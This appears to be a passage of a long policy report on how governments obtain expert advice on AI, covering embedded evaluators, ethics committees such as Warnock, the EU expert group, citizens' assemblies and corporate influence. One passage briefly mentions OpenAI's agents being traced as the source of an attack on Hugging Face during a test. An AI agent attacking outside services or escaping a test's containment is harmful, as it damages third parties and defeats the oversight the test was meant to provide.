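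In Britain, hearings more often lead to a written answer, because by convention the government replies to a parliamentary committee's published recommendations within two months. It can reject all of them, but it has to give reasons. The committee that in November listed ten gaps in the country's AI protections can expect a response early in 2027.

Public comment lets people take part even if nobody thought to invite them. The Trump administration received more than 10,000 comments when it was preparing its AI Action Plan in 2025. With so many, officials may simply look for familiar names or count how many people said the same thing. US law gives comments more weight when an agency makes a binding rule, because a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. That protection did not apply to the voluntary testing framework of August 2026.

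Fellowships put a scientist inside a legislator's office, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run one for Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. An outside organisation typically selects and pays the fellows, and the offices choose among them. A fellow can explain a technical report on the morning it comes out, suggest questions for a hearing or correct a definition before a bill is published. Few people outside the office learn what she advised, which lets her be frank but also hides any influence that the organisation paying her has on her advice. The office loses her expertise at the end of the year unless it hires her.

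### Evaluators inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for an extended period and can follow its research as it happens. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment at OpenAI. Baird wants Congress to require embedded reviewers immediately, without waiting for her proposed commission.

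A government institute that tests a finished model learns little about how the developer behaves during training and internal tests. An evaluator who could read the logs of OpenAI's agents might have traced the attack on Hugging Face to those agents sooner than the company did, and could at least have asked beforehand how well the test was sealed off.

Governments have long placed inspectors inside companies in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and bank supervisors keep examiners at the largest banks. The government pays these inspectors and has legal powers to act on what they find. The commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant, because people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise each other.

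A voluntary arrangement lacks these protections. The company can choose the evaluators, decide which rooms and records they have access to, and end the contract. METR's review of the attack was similarly limited in scope. An evaluator may also have to keep what she learns confidential, in which case she can't advise the government. For embedded evaluators to inform a government, a law or contract would have to let them report serious dangers to officials without the company's permission, and forbid the company from punishing them for it.

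### Comparing the routes

The judgements in this table are approximate. Embedded evaluators and the EU's Scientific Panel are too new to have much of a record.

| Route | Speed | Independence | Access to confidential information | Influence on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature's own office, such as the OTA | Often two years per study | Balanced between parties, but legislators control the budget | Some classified material | Committees can ignore it |
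| Government testing institute | Weeks per model | Publicly paid, but dependent on developers' cooperation | Unreleased models, by agreement | Reaches ministers and developers directly, but cannot compel them |
| EU Scientific Panel | Depends on votes and the AI Office | Members have no ties to providers; the Commission appoints them | Only if the AI Office agrees, and only for a few members | An alert opens the way to enforcement |
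| International assessments | Yearly, with shorter briefs in between | High, though a few people lead several of them | Almost none | Provide shared facts; no government has to respond |
| Code of practice under expert chairs | About nine months | Independent chairs, with heavy company involvement | Little | Very high, because the text shows companies how to comply |
| Temporary commission | Six months proposed; earlier ones took longer | Depends on the members | Can be high if Congress grants it | High when legislators already want to act |
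| Hearings and public comments | Days to months | Mixed; witnesses often have a stake | Little without a subpoena | Usually small, except on binding rules |
| Fellowships | Immediate | Depends on who pays | Whatever the office shares | Sometimes considerable, but hard to see |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially immediate | Weak if the company chooses and pays them | Potentially the greatest | None unless they may report to the government |

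## What can ethicists contribute, and by what authority?

Technical experts cannot settle everything a government asks them. A testing institute can measure how often a model helps people with hacking tasks, but a minister can't learn from its figures how much danger the public should accept in return for the model's benefits. Some governments consult ethicists on such questions, mostly philosophers, theologians and lawyers who study how people ought to act. But it is far from obvious that an ethicist knows anything about right and wrong that a minister doesn't.

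### Moral expertise

For much of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers thought they had no special knowledge of right and wrong to offer. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that telling people what they ought to do was "no part of the professional business of moral philosophers". Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972), arguing that good intentions are enough only when the right action is obvious. It may not be obvious, for example, whether someone overpaid by a rich man should tell him or give the money to famine relief. To answer a hard question well, people have to gather facts, decide which ones matter, combine them with their moral views and guard against bias from their own interests. Someone who wonders whether it is right to eat meat, for instance, may want the answer to be yes. Singer concludes that a person who understands moral arguments and has time to think should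 reach a well-founded answer more often than someone without either advantage.

Part of this advantage is time, and an official with three free months would also do better than a busy minister. But philosophers also get more practice than other people at noticing when beliefs conflict. For example, most of us think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, yet we don't condemn people who fail to spend the same sum on saving a child abroad. Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, grants that such an argument only offers a choice, since anyone can escape it by giving up one of the beliefs. A philosopher can therefore show a minister that two of her beliefs conflict without being able to prove which is wrong.

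Philosophers' quick verdicts also deserve little special trust. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and two other groups the same moral puzzles in different orders. The order swayed all the groups by similar amounts, and affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed. Philosophers may do better with months to think and colleagues to criticise them, which the experiment did not test. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries and found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers are not impartial judges of their own expertise, and those surveyed disagreed about what it consists of.

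David Archard, who later chaired Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, argued in 2011 that moral philosophers are not moral experts and should not want to be. His reason was that even an elaborate moral theory ultimately rests on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people already know and live by. He did not rely on the familiar complaint that philosophers disagree too much. Philosophers may be better at developing common-sense precepts into a full set of judgements, but he thought they should not want others to defer to them, because people should make up their own minds and a democracy should decide for itself.

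Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects the argument from common-sense morality. That argument does seem too quick, since people hire accountants even though everyone can add. Archard's point about deference is harder to answer. A minister who adopts an ethicist's conclusion on trust cannot explain to voters why it is right. If she understands the argument, she can defend it as her own, and it no longer matters whether an expert thought of it.

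### A philosopher on a commission

Dan Brock had a different worry, which came from his experience as a staff philosopher on a US presidential commission on medical ethics that sat from 1978 to 1983. In "Truth or Consequences" (1987), he argued that a philosopher should follow an argument wherever it leads, whereas policymakers must care first about what will happen to those affected.

Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle (2023) retell Brock's main example in *Truth and consequences*. Many commissioners believed that killing is far worse than letting someone die, and that a doctor who withdraws life support only lets the patient die. Brock agreed that doctors may sometimes withdraw life support, but he thought this reasoning was unsound. If he had convinced the commissioners, they might have decided that withdrawing it was wrong, and patients would have suffered. So the staff let some bad arguments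 pass, avoided extreme views and presented their proposals in ways that would appeal to the people with power. Brock thought this was responsible but also manipulative, and he concluded that philosophers should work in policy only for short periods.

Another philosopher, Frances Kamm, holds that the philosopher's main role is to educate the commissioners, and that the philosopher may owe them the truth even if a worse policy follows. Mitchell and colleagues think that dilemmas as sharp as Brock's are rare. They also think that a process that regularly rewards manipulation is a bad one, and that the philosopher should say so while taking part in it.

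Brock could also have tried to give the commissioners a better reason for the same conclusion, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment. This might have failed, but it would have been honest. An adviser on AI would face the same temptation if a minister supported a good law because she had misread a study. Keeping quiet might save the law for now, but the minister could not defend it once an opponent read the study properly.

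### What ethicists can usefully do

Ethicists can help a government by clarifying concepts, without being treated as authorities on right and wrong. Suppose a ministry and a developer both promise to keep an AI agent "under human control". The ministry means that a person approves each action, while the developer means that a person could switch the agent off. If nobody asks what they mean, they may discover the difference only after an accident.

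Ethicists can also point out value choices hidden in technical advice. Suppose engineers can set a safety filter in two ways. The strict setting blocks 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons and 5% of harmless chemistry questions. The loose setting blocks 95% and 0.5%. Engineers who recommend the strict setting as "technically optimal" have decided that stopping four more dangerous requests in every 100 is worth turning away 45 more harmless ones in every 1,000. That judgment may well be right, but it doesn't follow from their measurements alone.

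Proposing compromises is harder for philosophers. Jonathan Wolff, in the *Conclusion* to a book on ethics and public policy, warns that a philosopher who applies a theory "neat" usually proposes something unlikely to be adopted. His example is Singer's argument that all animals are equal. A workable compromise gives each side its own reason to tolerate a rule that neither would have chosen. Britain's rule on embryo research is probably the best-known case.

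### The Warnock Committee

In July 1978 a woman in England gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The technique also let scientists study living human embryos in the laboratory. Four years later the government appointed a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend policy. According to Hansard (1984), the record of Parliament, the members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian. Their task included ethical questions of the kind that the biologists at Asilomar had set aside.

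The committee began by changing the question. Many people wanted to know when an embryo becomes a person. In the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), members replied that this looks like a question of fact, but that any answer mixes facts with moral judgements. They asked instead how it is right to treat an embryo. The people and organisations who gave evidence had proposed very different limits on research:

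| Limit after fertilisation | Reason |
|---|---|
| No research at all | The embryo is human, could become a person and cannot consent |
| About 6 days | The embryo begins to implant in the womb |
| About 11 to 13 days | Implantation is complete |
| 17 days | Early neural development begins |
| 22 to 23 days, or slightly earlier | The first beginnings of the central nervous system appear |
| Considerably later | The nervous system starts to work, so the embryo might feel pain |

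The committee chose 14 days, which the British Medical Association also favoured. A heap of cells called the primitive streak forms at about 15 days. It marks the start of an individual embryo's development and is the last stage at which identical twins can arise. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, dates the decision to use this landmark to a meeting on 9 November 1983. A US government report had already suggested 14 days in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*.

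No moral theory sets the limit for embryo research at 14 days. Someone who thinks an embryo has the same right to life as a child will forbid all such research, while someone who counts only pleasure and pain will allow it for at least another week. The committee admitted that no stage of development is biologically more important than the rest. It still wanted a precise limit because the evidence showed that people generally wanted some limit, even though they disagreed about where to put it.

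A limit set in days also makes a good law. The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains that Warnock knew a law needs certainty, and that everyone can count days in the same way, whereas people may disagree about whether an embryo has reached a given stage. Similarly, a fixed voting age works much better than testing each voter's wisdom would, even though nobody becomes wise on their eighteenth birthday. The exact number is partly arbitrary in both cases, but there are reasons for choosing the approximate range. Several of the proposed limits for embryos fell between 11 and 17 days, and the primitive streak gave people who cared about individuality a reason to set the limit there.

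Nine of the committee's 16 members supported the compromise in full. Three opposed all embryo research, and the other four accepted research on embryos left over from IVF but opposed creating embryos for research. The dissenters published their reasons, with their names, in the same report.

A compromise lets people stop arguing without showing who was right, and later advisers can mistake it for an answer. *Reviewing politics* (New Statesman, 2000) complained that a new expert report on stem cells had not considered whether it was right to create a human life for research, because Warnock's committee had supposedly settled the matter.

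The committee also recommended an independent licensing authority with a lay chair and many lay members, since its main task would be to protect the public interest. Parliament would set the 14-day limit, and the authority would decide on individual projects. Members wanted new laws but saw "real dangers in the law intervening too fast and too extensively" where the public had not reached a consensus. Parliament nearly ignored their advice in February 1985, when MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 created the authority and made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory after 14 days or once the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

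Warnock asked in a 1984 lecture what gives such a committee its authority. Governments hoped that philosophers would prove their policies right, but argument can never settle some moral disagreements. Warnock argues in *Philosophy and Public Policy* that the law sets a minimum for everyone, so a committee should recommend a society in which nobody "need feel positively ashamed to live". People can still follow stricter rules themselves. On this view, ethicists can be useful without being right about ultimate questions, but they have to argue in public for a framework that Parliament can accept or reject. Warnock also warned philosophers not to become "the poodles of a political party".

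Few ethicists have had as much influence since. Wilson (2025), in *The marketplace of ideas*, finds it hard to name similar cases today, and says that politicians who would once have turned to prominent philosophers now look elsewhere for advice.

### Moving the line

For about 25 years, the 14-day limit barely restricted scientists, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 researchers kept embryos alive for 13 days. The Progress Educational Trust's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* describes the subsequent calls for a later limit, which might help scientists understand some miscarriages and forms of infertility. In November 2024 the licensing authority backed an extension to 28 days, which would require a new Act of Parliament.

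A 28-day limit would allow research past the point when the nervous system begins to form, at 22 to 23 days. Its supporters could reply that the early nervous system doesn't work yet and that the embryo feels nothing. But people who accepted 14 days as a barrier may feel cheated if it moves as soon as it starts to restrict research. The new experiments show that later research is possible and might be useful, but not that an embryo matters less at 20 days than people thought in 1984.

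The older dispute about creating embryos for research also continues. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted to allow it by only 38 to 35, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos exclusivamente para investigar* (2026). The new law keeps the 14-day limit.

Governments that set limits on AI capabilities should expect similar quarrels. A developer can easily accept a limit that no model has reached, but the agreement is harder to honor once one does.

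### The European Commission's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. They came from companies, universities and civil society, and the chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. In April 2019 the group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements. The AI Act refers to them in its preamble, and most of them have a counterpart among its legal duties:

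| Requirement of 2019 | Closest counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on the quality of training data; the GDPR covers most of privacy |
| Transparency | Instructions for users; companies must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
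| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Developers check their data for bias; some users assess effects on people's rights |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes; developers of general-purpose models record energy use |
| Accountability | Record-keeping, fines and a right to an explanation of some decisions |

This is a lot of influence for an advisory group, although the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The argument was about what the group left out. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was by his count one of only four ethicists among the group's 52 members. He had the task of drafting "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe, and worked on them with Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando. Their list included autonomous lethal weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no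 longer understand or control.

When the guidelines came out, Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the chair had asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, along with members who wanted a positive vision, had then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. He called the result "ethics washing", meaning that industry used a debate about ethics to delay binding law. He also thought the guidelines were the best in the world at the time.

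This is one member's account, but it fits the published text, which mentions only "critical concerns". It doesn't show why members objected. Some may have feared for their products, and others may have thought voluntary guidelines were the wrong place for bans. Two months later, the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals.

The AI Act has prohibited harmful social scoring by companies and governments since February 2025. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament had also demanded prohibitions, so it is impossible to tell how much the group contributed to this one. The Act does not cover military AI, including autonomous weapons, and does not generally ban AI that people cannot understand or control.

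The Warnock Committee handled disagreement better than the Commission's group did. The committee's dissenters could explain themselves in its report, while Metzinger had to go to a newspaper. The committee also gave Parliament something definite to vote on, a 14-day limit, so scientists would know exactly when to stop. The Commission's group asked for "transparency", which a company can endorse without knowing what it will have to disclose. The group found it easier to agree partly because it left most of the hard choices to legislators.

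### Two questions that facts do not settle

Controlling advanced AI involves choices of this kind. Suppose an AI agent can respond to failures in a power grid faster than people can. Experts agree that if it had to wait for a person's approval, longer blackouts would kill about 20 more people a year. They also agree that if it didn't wait, there would be a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that nobody could stop and that would kill 50,000 people. That is an average of 5 deaths a year, so letting the agent act alone would save about 15 lives a year on average.

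A minister might still insist on approval, and an ethicist can help her find out why by asking whether she would do so if the worst case killed only 500 people. If she would not, her objection is to catastrophe, and safety research could address it. If she would, she probably believes that people should keep the final say over systems their lives depend on. Better tests will not change her mind, and she should defend that belief openly instead of asking for more data.

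The privacy question concerns what people tell chatbots. Suppose a developer scans the conversations of 100 million users for signs that someone is planning an attack. Its staff read 5,000 suspicious conversations a year, and 50 of those come from people who are planning one. The other 4,950 may come from people who were writing a thriller or describing an angry fantasy, and a stranger has now read them. Even if everyone accepts these figures, they don't show whether the intrusion is justified.

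It helps to separate the harm of being read from the harm of being reported, because someone may tolerate the first but not the second. A compromise might let software do the scanning, require two reviewers to agree that a threat is serious, and require a judge's permission before the police learn a name, except in an emergency. Privacy campaigners would still dislike the scanning and the police would dislike the delay, but each might prefer the compromise to the other's first choice.

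### Asking the public

If ethicists cannot claim authority over such choices, a government can put the choices to ordinary citizens. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members of the public by lottery, usually so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several days or weekends, and vote on recommendations.

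A judge chaired Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens, which ran from 2016 to 2018. After five weekends on abortion, which the constitution almost completely prohibited, 64% of those voting favoured allowing it for any reason. Many politicians thought the country would not go that far. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters supported removing the ban. The assembly showed politicians what a varied group of people might conclude after hearing the arguments, though it did not decide the matter.

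Public deliberation on AI has had less power. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, brought together 50 members of the public to discuss face recognition and similar technologies. The participants asked for stronger laws and independent oversight, but the government had not commissioned the discussions and did not have to reply.

Choosing members by lottery makes an assembly hard to lobby in advance, and the members have no careers in the field to protect. But the organisers choose the question and the speakers, and either choice can bias the result. Ninety-nine people are also too few to measure public opinion precisely. A majority can hold inconsistent views or overlook a minority, and ethicists know how to look for both mistakes.

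Ethicists and citizens therefore work better together. Ethicists can set out the options and point out contradictions, while citizens decide which considerations matter most to them. Britain is trying something similar with the 14-day rule on embryo research. For its review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics invited members of the public to consider three possible approaches, which its *Public dialogue* presents through nine fictional conversations. In one, a father and daughter discuss their differing views on embryo research and the role of their Christian faith.

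An assembly takes months, as Cambridge's public review of recombinant DNA research did, so a government that wants citizens' advice on the power-grid question should ask for it before a company has an agent to sell. The government should also promise in advance to answer their recommendations in writing.

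## Whose advice is heard, and does it change decisions?

A government can answer its advisers in writing and still do what it had already planned. Whether advice affects a decision depends partly on who gives it and what they are trying to achieve.

### Four roles for experts

The American political scientist Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles that experts can play. Suppose a minister is worried that attackers can hijack AI coding agents:

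| Role | What the expert does | What the minister gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without trying to affect policy | A published paper on why the hijacking works |
| Science arbiter | Answers questions that science can settle | A measurement of how often a particular agent fails |
| Issue advocate | Argues for one policy or a narrow range | A case for banning agents from power stations |
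| Honest broker | Clarifies or widens the choice of policies | A list that includes a ban, compulsory testing and waiting for a fix, with the likely results of each |

Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, because funders usually expect research to be useful. He thinks open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but he warns against "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present the policy they prefer as if science alone had led to it. An engineer who calls one setting of a safety filter "technically optimal" may be doing this without realising it.

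The right role for an expert depends on the decision. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with a national policy on abortion. Everyone wants to survive the tornado, so people mainly need a science arbiter to tell them where it is heading. People disagree about abortion because their values differ, and no measurement will settle the argument. With advanced AI, people disagree about both values and facts.

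This makes an honest broker especially useful, but it also makes the role especially hard. She has to describe what would follow from each policy, which experts dispute. She also has to decide which policies to include. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence may accuse her of helping the industry if she leaves it out, while opponents may say she has made an extreme idea look reasonable if she includes it. Pielke thinks one person can rarely be an honest broker in a political dispute, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. He recommends committees, though someone still has to choose their members.

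### What people send to regulators

Anyone can send a US agency a comment on a proposed rule. In the preprint *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined what evidence these comments contain. They searched the government's official journal for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and kept 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. All 40 were closely related to AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report.

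The 40 processes received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed duplicates and anything shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals, so the results describe organisations much better than they describe the public.

An AI model then extracted the citations. The researchers compared its work with comments they had marked up by hand, and found that it caught 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on their form. About a fifth of what it extracted was wrong. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites, and more than half were websites. Companies sent more of the comments than any other group, so the researchers compared everyone else with them, adjusting for the length of each comment:

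| Who commented | All citations, relative to companies | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | 3.4 times | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times | No clear difference | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
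| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | 0.4 times | 0.5 times |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The figure for research cited by government bodies, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 14. But overall, companies cited less research than every other kind of organisation, even though many have called for evidence-based policy. This pattern goes against the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence nobody else can match.

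Tran and colleagues also found that more than half of commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these citations. These were 13 civil-society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Of the research that universities cited, 40% was their own, compared with 16% for companies. This contradicts the researchers' suggestion at one point that companies refer to their own research most often. However, the companies' own research was less likely to have passed peer review.

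Tran and colleagues have too little evidence to call civil-society groups honest brokers. They base the label on the many kinds of sources these groups cite, but a campaigner who cites 40 sources in favour of a ban is still an issue advocate, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported.

The study also cannot show whether anyone in government was persuaded. Many of the processes have not led to a rule, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. Research on other US rules is mixed. Several studies found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters had a disproportionate effect on final rules, but researchers who used computers to compare large numbers of comments with the rules found weak links at best. A company may also cite few sources because it has better ways to make its case, such as a private dinner between an executive and a senator.

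### How companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, studies these other channels. Under their definition, regulatory capture occurs only if a policy harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. A law that companies like is therefore not captured if it serves the public well.

They carried out 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. These were the channels that interviewees most often considered important:

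| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and solutions, for example by stressing a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby through private meetings, dinners and trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund research and provide computing power that universities lack |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold details of their systems and publicise the successes |
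| Status | 7 | Rely on officials' respect for famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles and hold events with news organisations |

Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were already important, and only one mentioned swamping officials with information. This last result fits what Tran and colleagues later found in the comments.

These numbers measure how many experts thought a channel mattered, not how much it achieved. The researchers showed interviewees a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers, and nobody from the industry had a chance to dispute those answers. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 and the change of president.

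Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to keep out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to protect themselves from competition. But it adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health-care providers and others, who could also try to influence a regulator to serve their interests. For example, a rule that stopped chatbots from answering simple legal questions might protect lawyers more than their clients.

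Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about major AI events for signs of corporate influence and, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, identified 27 established patterns of capture. News articles are good evidence that companies try to influence governments but weaker evidence that they succeed, because journalists can seldom find out what an official would have done otherwise.

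### Fellows paid by a philanthropist

Philanthropists, as well as companies, pay for advice. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. A new non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, placed them.

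Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Critics made two complaints. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. The AI researcher Deborah Raji worried more about the funder's beliefs. She feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies.

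Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals and did not select fellows for their views on long-term risks or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows and that money did not motivate its work. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy.

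The promise weakens the suspicion that the funder wanted to make money, but it does not answer Raji's objection, because sincere beliefs can also narrow the advice Congress hears. Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also wrote that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview, so the document supports neither side completely.

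Politico showed that the fellows had a chance to influence legislation, but not that any fellow changed a bill. Blumenthal's office and one other said the senator made his own decisions, and a third said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. Congress has not passed a licensing law since. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that technical experts in an office sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. If so, fellows may have the opposite effect from the one Raji feared.

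According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge encourages people to donate to Horizon, so it is not neutral, but its claim eases the worry that fellows use Congress as a route to a job in the industry.

Congress could settle much of this dispute by paying for its own experts. Zwetsloot himself told Politico that government offices should ideally have permanent technical staff, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering them.

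### Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence

On 2 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a council to give his government "independent" advice on AI. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, lists its 13 members:

| Main background | Members |
|---|---|
| AI research and governance | Yoshua Bengio; Sanja Fidler, who led a laboratory at Nvidia; Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance; Valérie Pisano, head of the research institute Mila |
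| Business and investment | Ajay Agrawal, an economist and investor; Jordan Jacobs of the investment firm Radical Ventures; Michelle Zatlyn of the internet company Cloudflare; John Graham, head of CPP Investments; Eric Lamarre, an adviser at McKinsey; Louis Vachon, a former bank chief |
| Government and politics | Patrick Pichette, head of the government's new digital agency; Senator Thomas Pitfield; Jody Thomas, a former national security adviser |

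The council can only advise. Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council* reports that ministers and their departments keep responsibility for policy, and that a small team in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister, will support the council.

The argument is about the word "independent". Pitfield, Carney's former principal secretary, has worked on several Liberal election campaigns, and Carney appointed him to the Senate this summer. Conservatives say Pichette gave the maximum legal donation to Carney's party leadership campaign. Carney chose Pichette to run the digital agency a month before naming him to the council.

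Others object to the members' commercial interests. Coleman (2026), in *They Put the Foxes on the AI Council and Called It Independent*, points out that Radical Ventures is raising a $4 billion fund and that nobody on the council represents workers. His article is an opinion piece that relies partly on other people's claims, but the general concern is reasonable, because an investor in AI companies could profit if the council recommends spending more public money on AI. Academics made similar complaints about an earlier 27-person task force that included Agrawal and Pichette. The law professor Teresa Scassa called it "skewed towards industry voices", according to Castanet's *Experts says Ottawa’s new AI task force is skewed towards industry*.

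Some of these objections have answers. The council's main tasks include getting more Canadians to use AI and building infrastructure, and people who have run large organisations know about both. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory* that the government also has separate councils on AI and labour and on AI and culture. But workers may have less influence on a separate council if the prime minister pays more attention to this one.

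Carney's office says he will "play an active role" in setting the council's agenda. This makes him more likely to listen, since people usually take more interest in answers to their own questions. It also lets him keep awkward questions off the agenda. A council that chose its own questions would be more independent but easier to ignore.

The council was only two months old in December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it has changed any decision. It adds to the influence of Bengio, who already leads both international assessments and helped write the EU's code of practice.

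### Why independent experts are scarce

Hardly anyone outside a few companies has trained a leading model, so a government that excludes advisers with financial ties to those companies gets more independent but less informed advice. An engineer who left a developer last month knows how its safety tests work, but she may still own shares in it. A professor who has never worked for a developer may have to guess how the tests work.

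Academics often depend on the companies too, because universities lack the computing power to study large models on their own. One researcher told Wei and colleagues about a small group at an AI fairness conference who were all very critical of corporate influence, though a large share of them had at some point been affiliated with DeepMind, now part of Google. Another interviewee compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s. Few credible leaders on AI policy have no industry ties, and many officials may want a job in the industry later.

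Advice can be sound despite these ties. The former congressional staffer said companies' experts were helpful, but mixed useful information with claims that suited their employers. The staffer also warned that companies prefer to argue about technical details, because they know more about them than officials do and can produce more statistics. Once officials argue on those terms, the staffer said, "it feels like you're just losing".

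### What might help

Most proposed remedies are sensible, but few have good evidence behind them.

**Disclosure of interests.** Someone who knows that an adviser owns shares in a developer may still not know how far to discount the advice. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did worse. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence. Governments should still require disclosure, because it helps journalists and opponents find conflicts, but they shouldn't treat a declared conflict as harmless.

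**Public funding.** Wei and colleagues recommend more independent funding for government expertise, universities and civil society. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that public money can attract skilled people and produce useful tests, but not that publicly paid advisers are less biased. Politicians can also cut off advisers they dislike, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment shows. Public funding is still probably the most important remedy, because officials need some expertise of their own to judge what everyone else tells them.

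**Published advice.** Publishing advice lets outsiders check the evidence, as cryptographers did with key escrow. It could also expose companies that tell the public one thing and officials another. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A publication rule that covers only formal submissions would miss informal conversations, so officials would also have to publish records of their meetings. Advice that contains trade secrets or details useful to attackers would need an exception.

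**A duty to reply** has had modest results, which researchers have measured more directly than those of the other remedies. US agencies must consider the comments they receive on proposed rules. Alexander Love, whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect themselves in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

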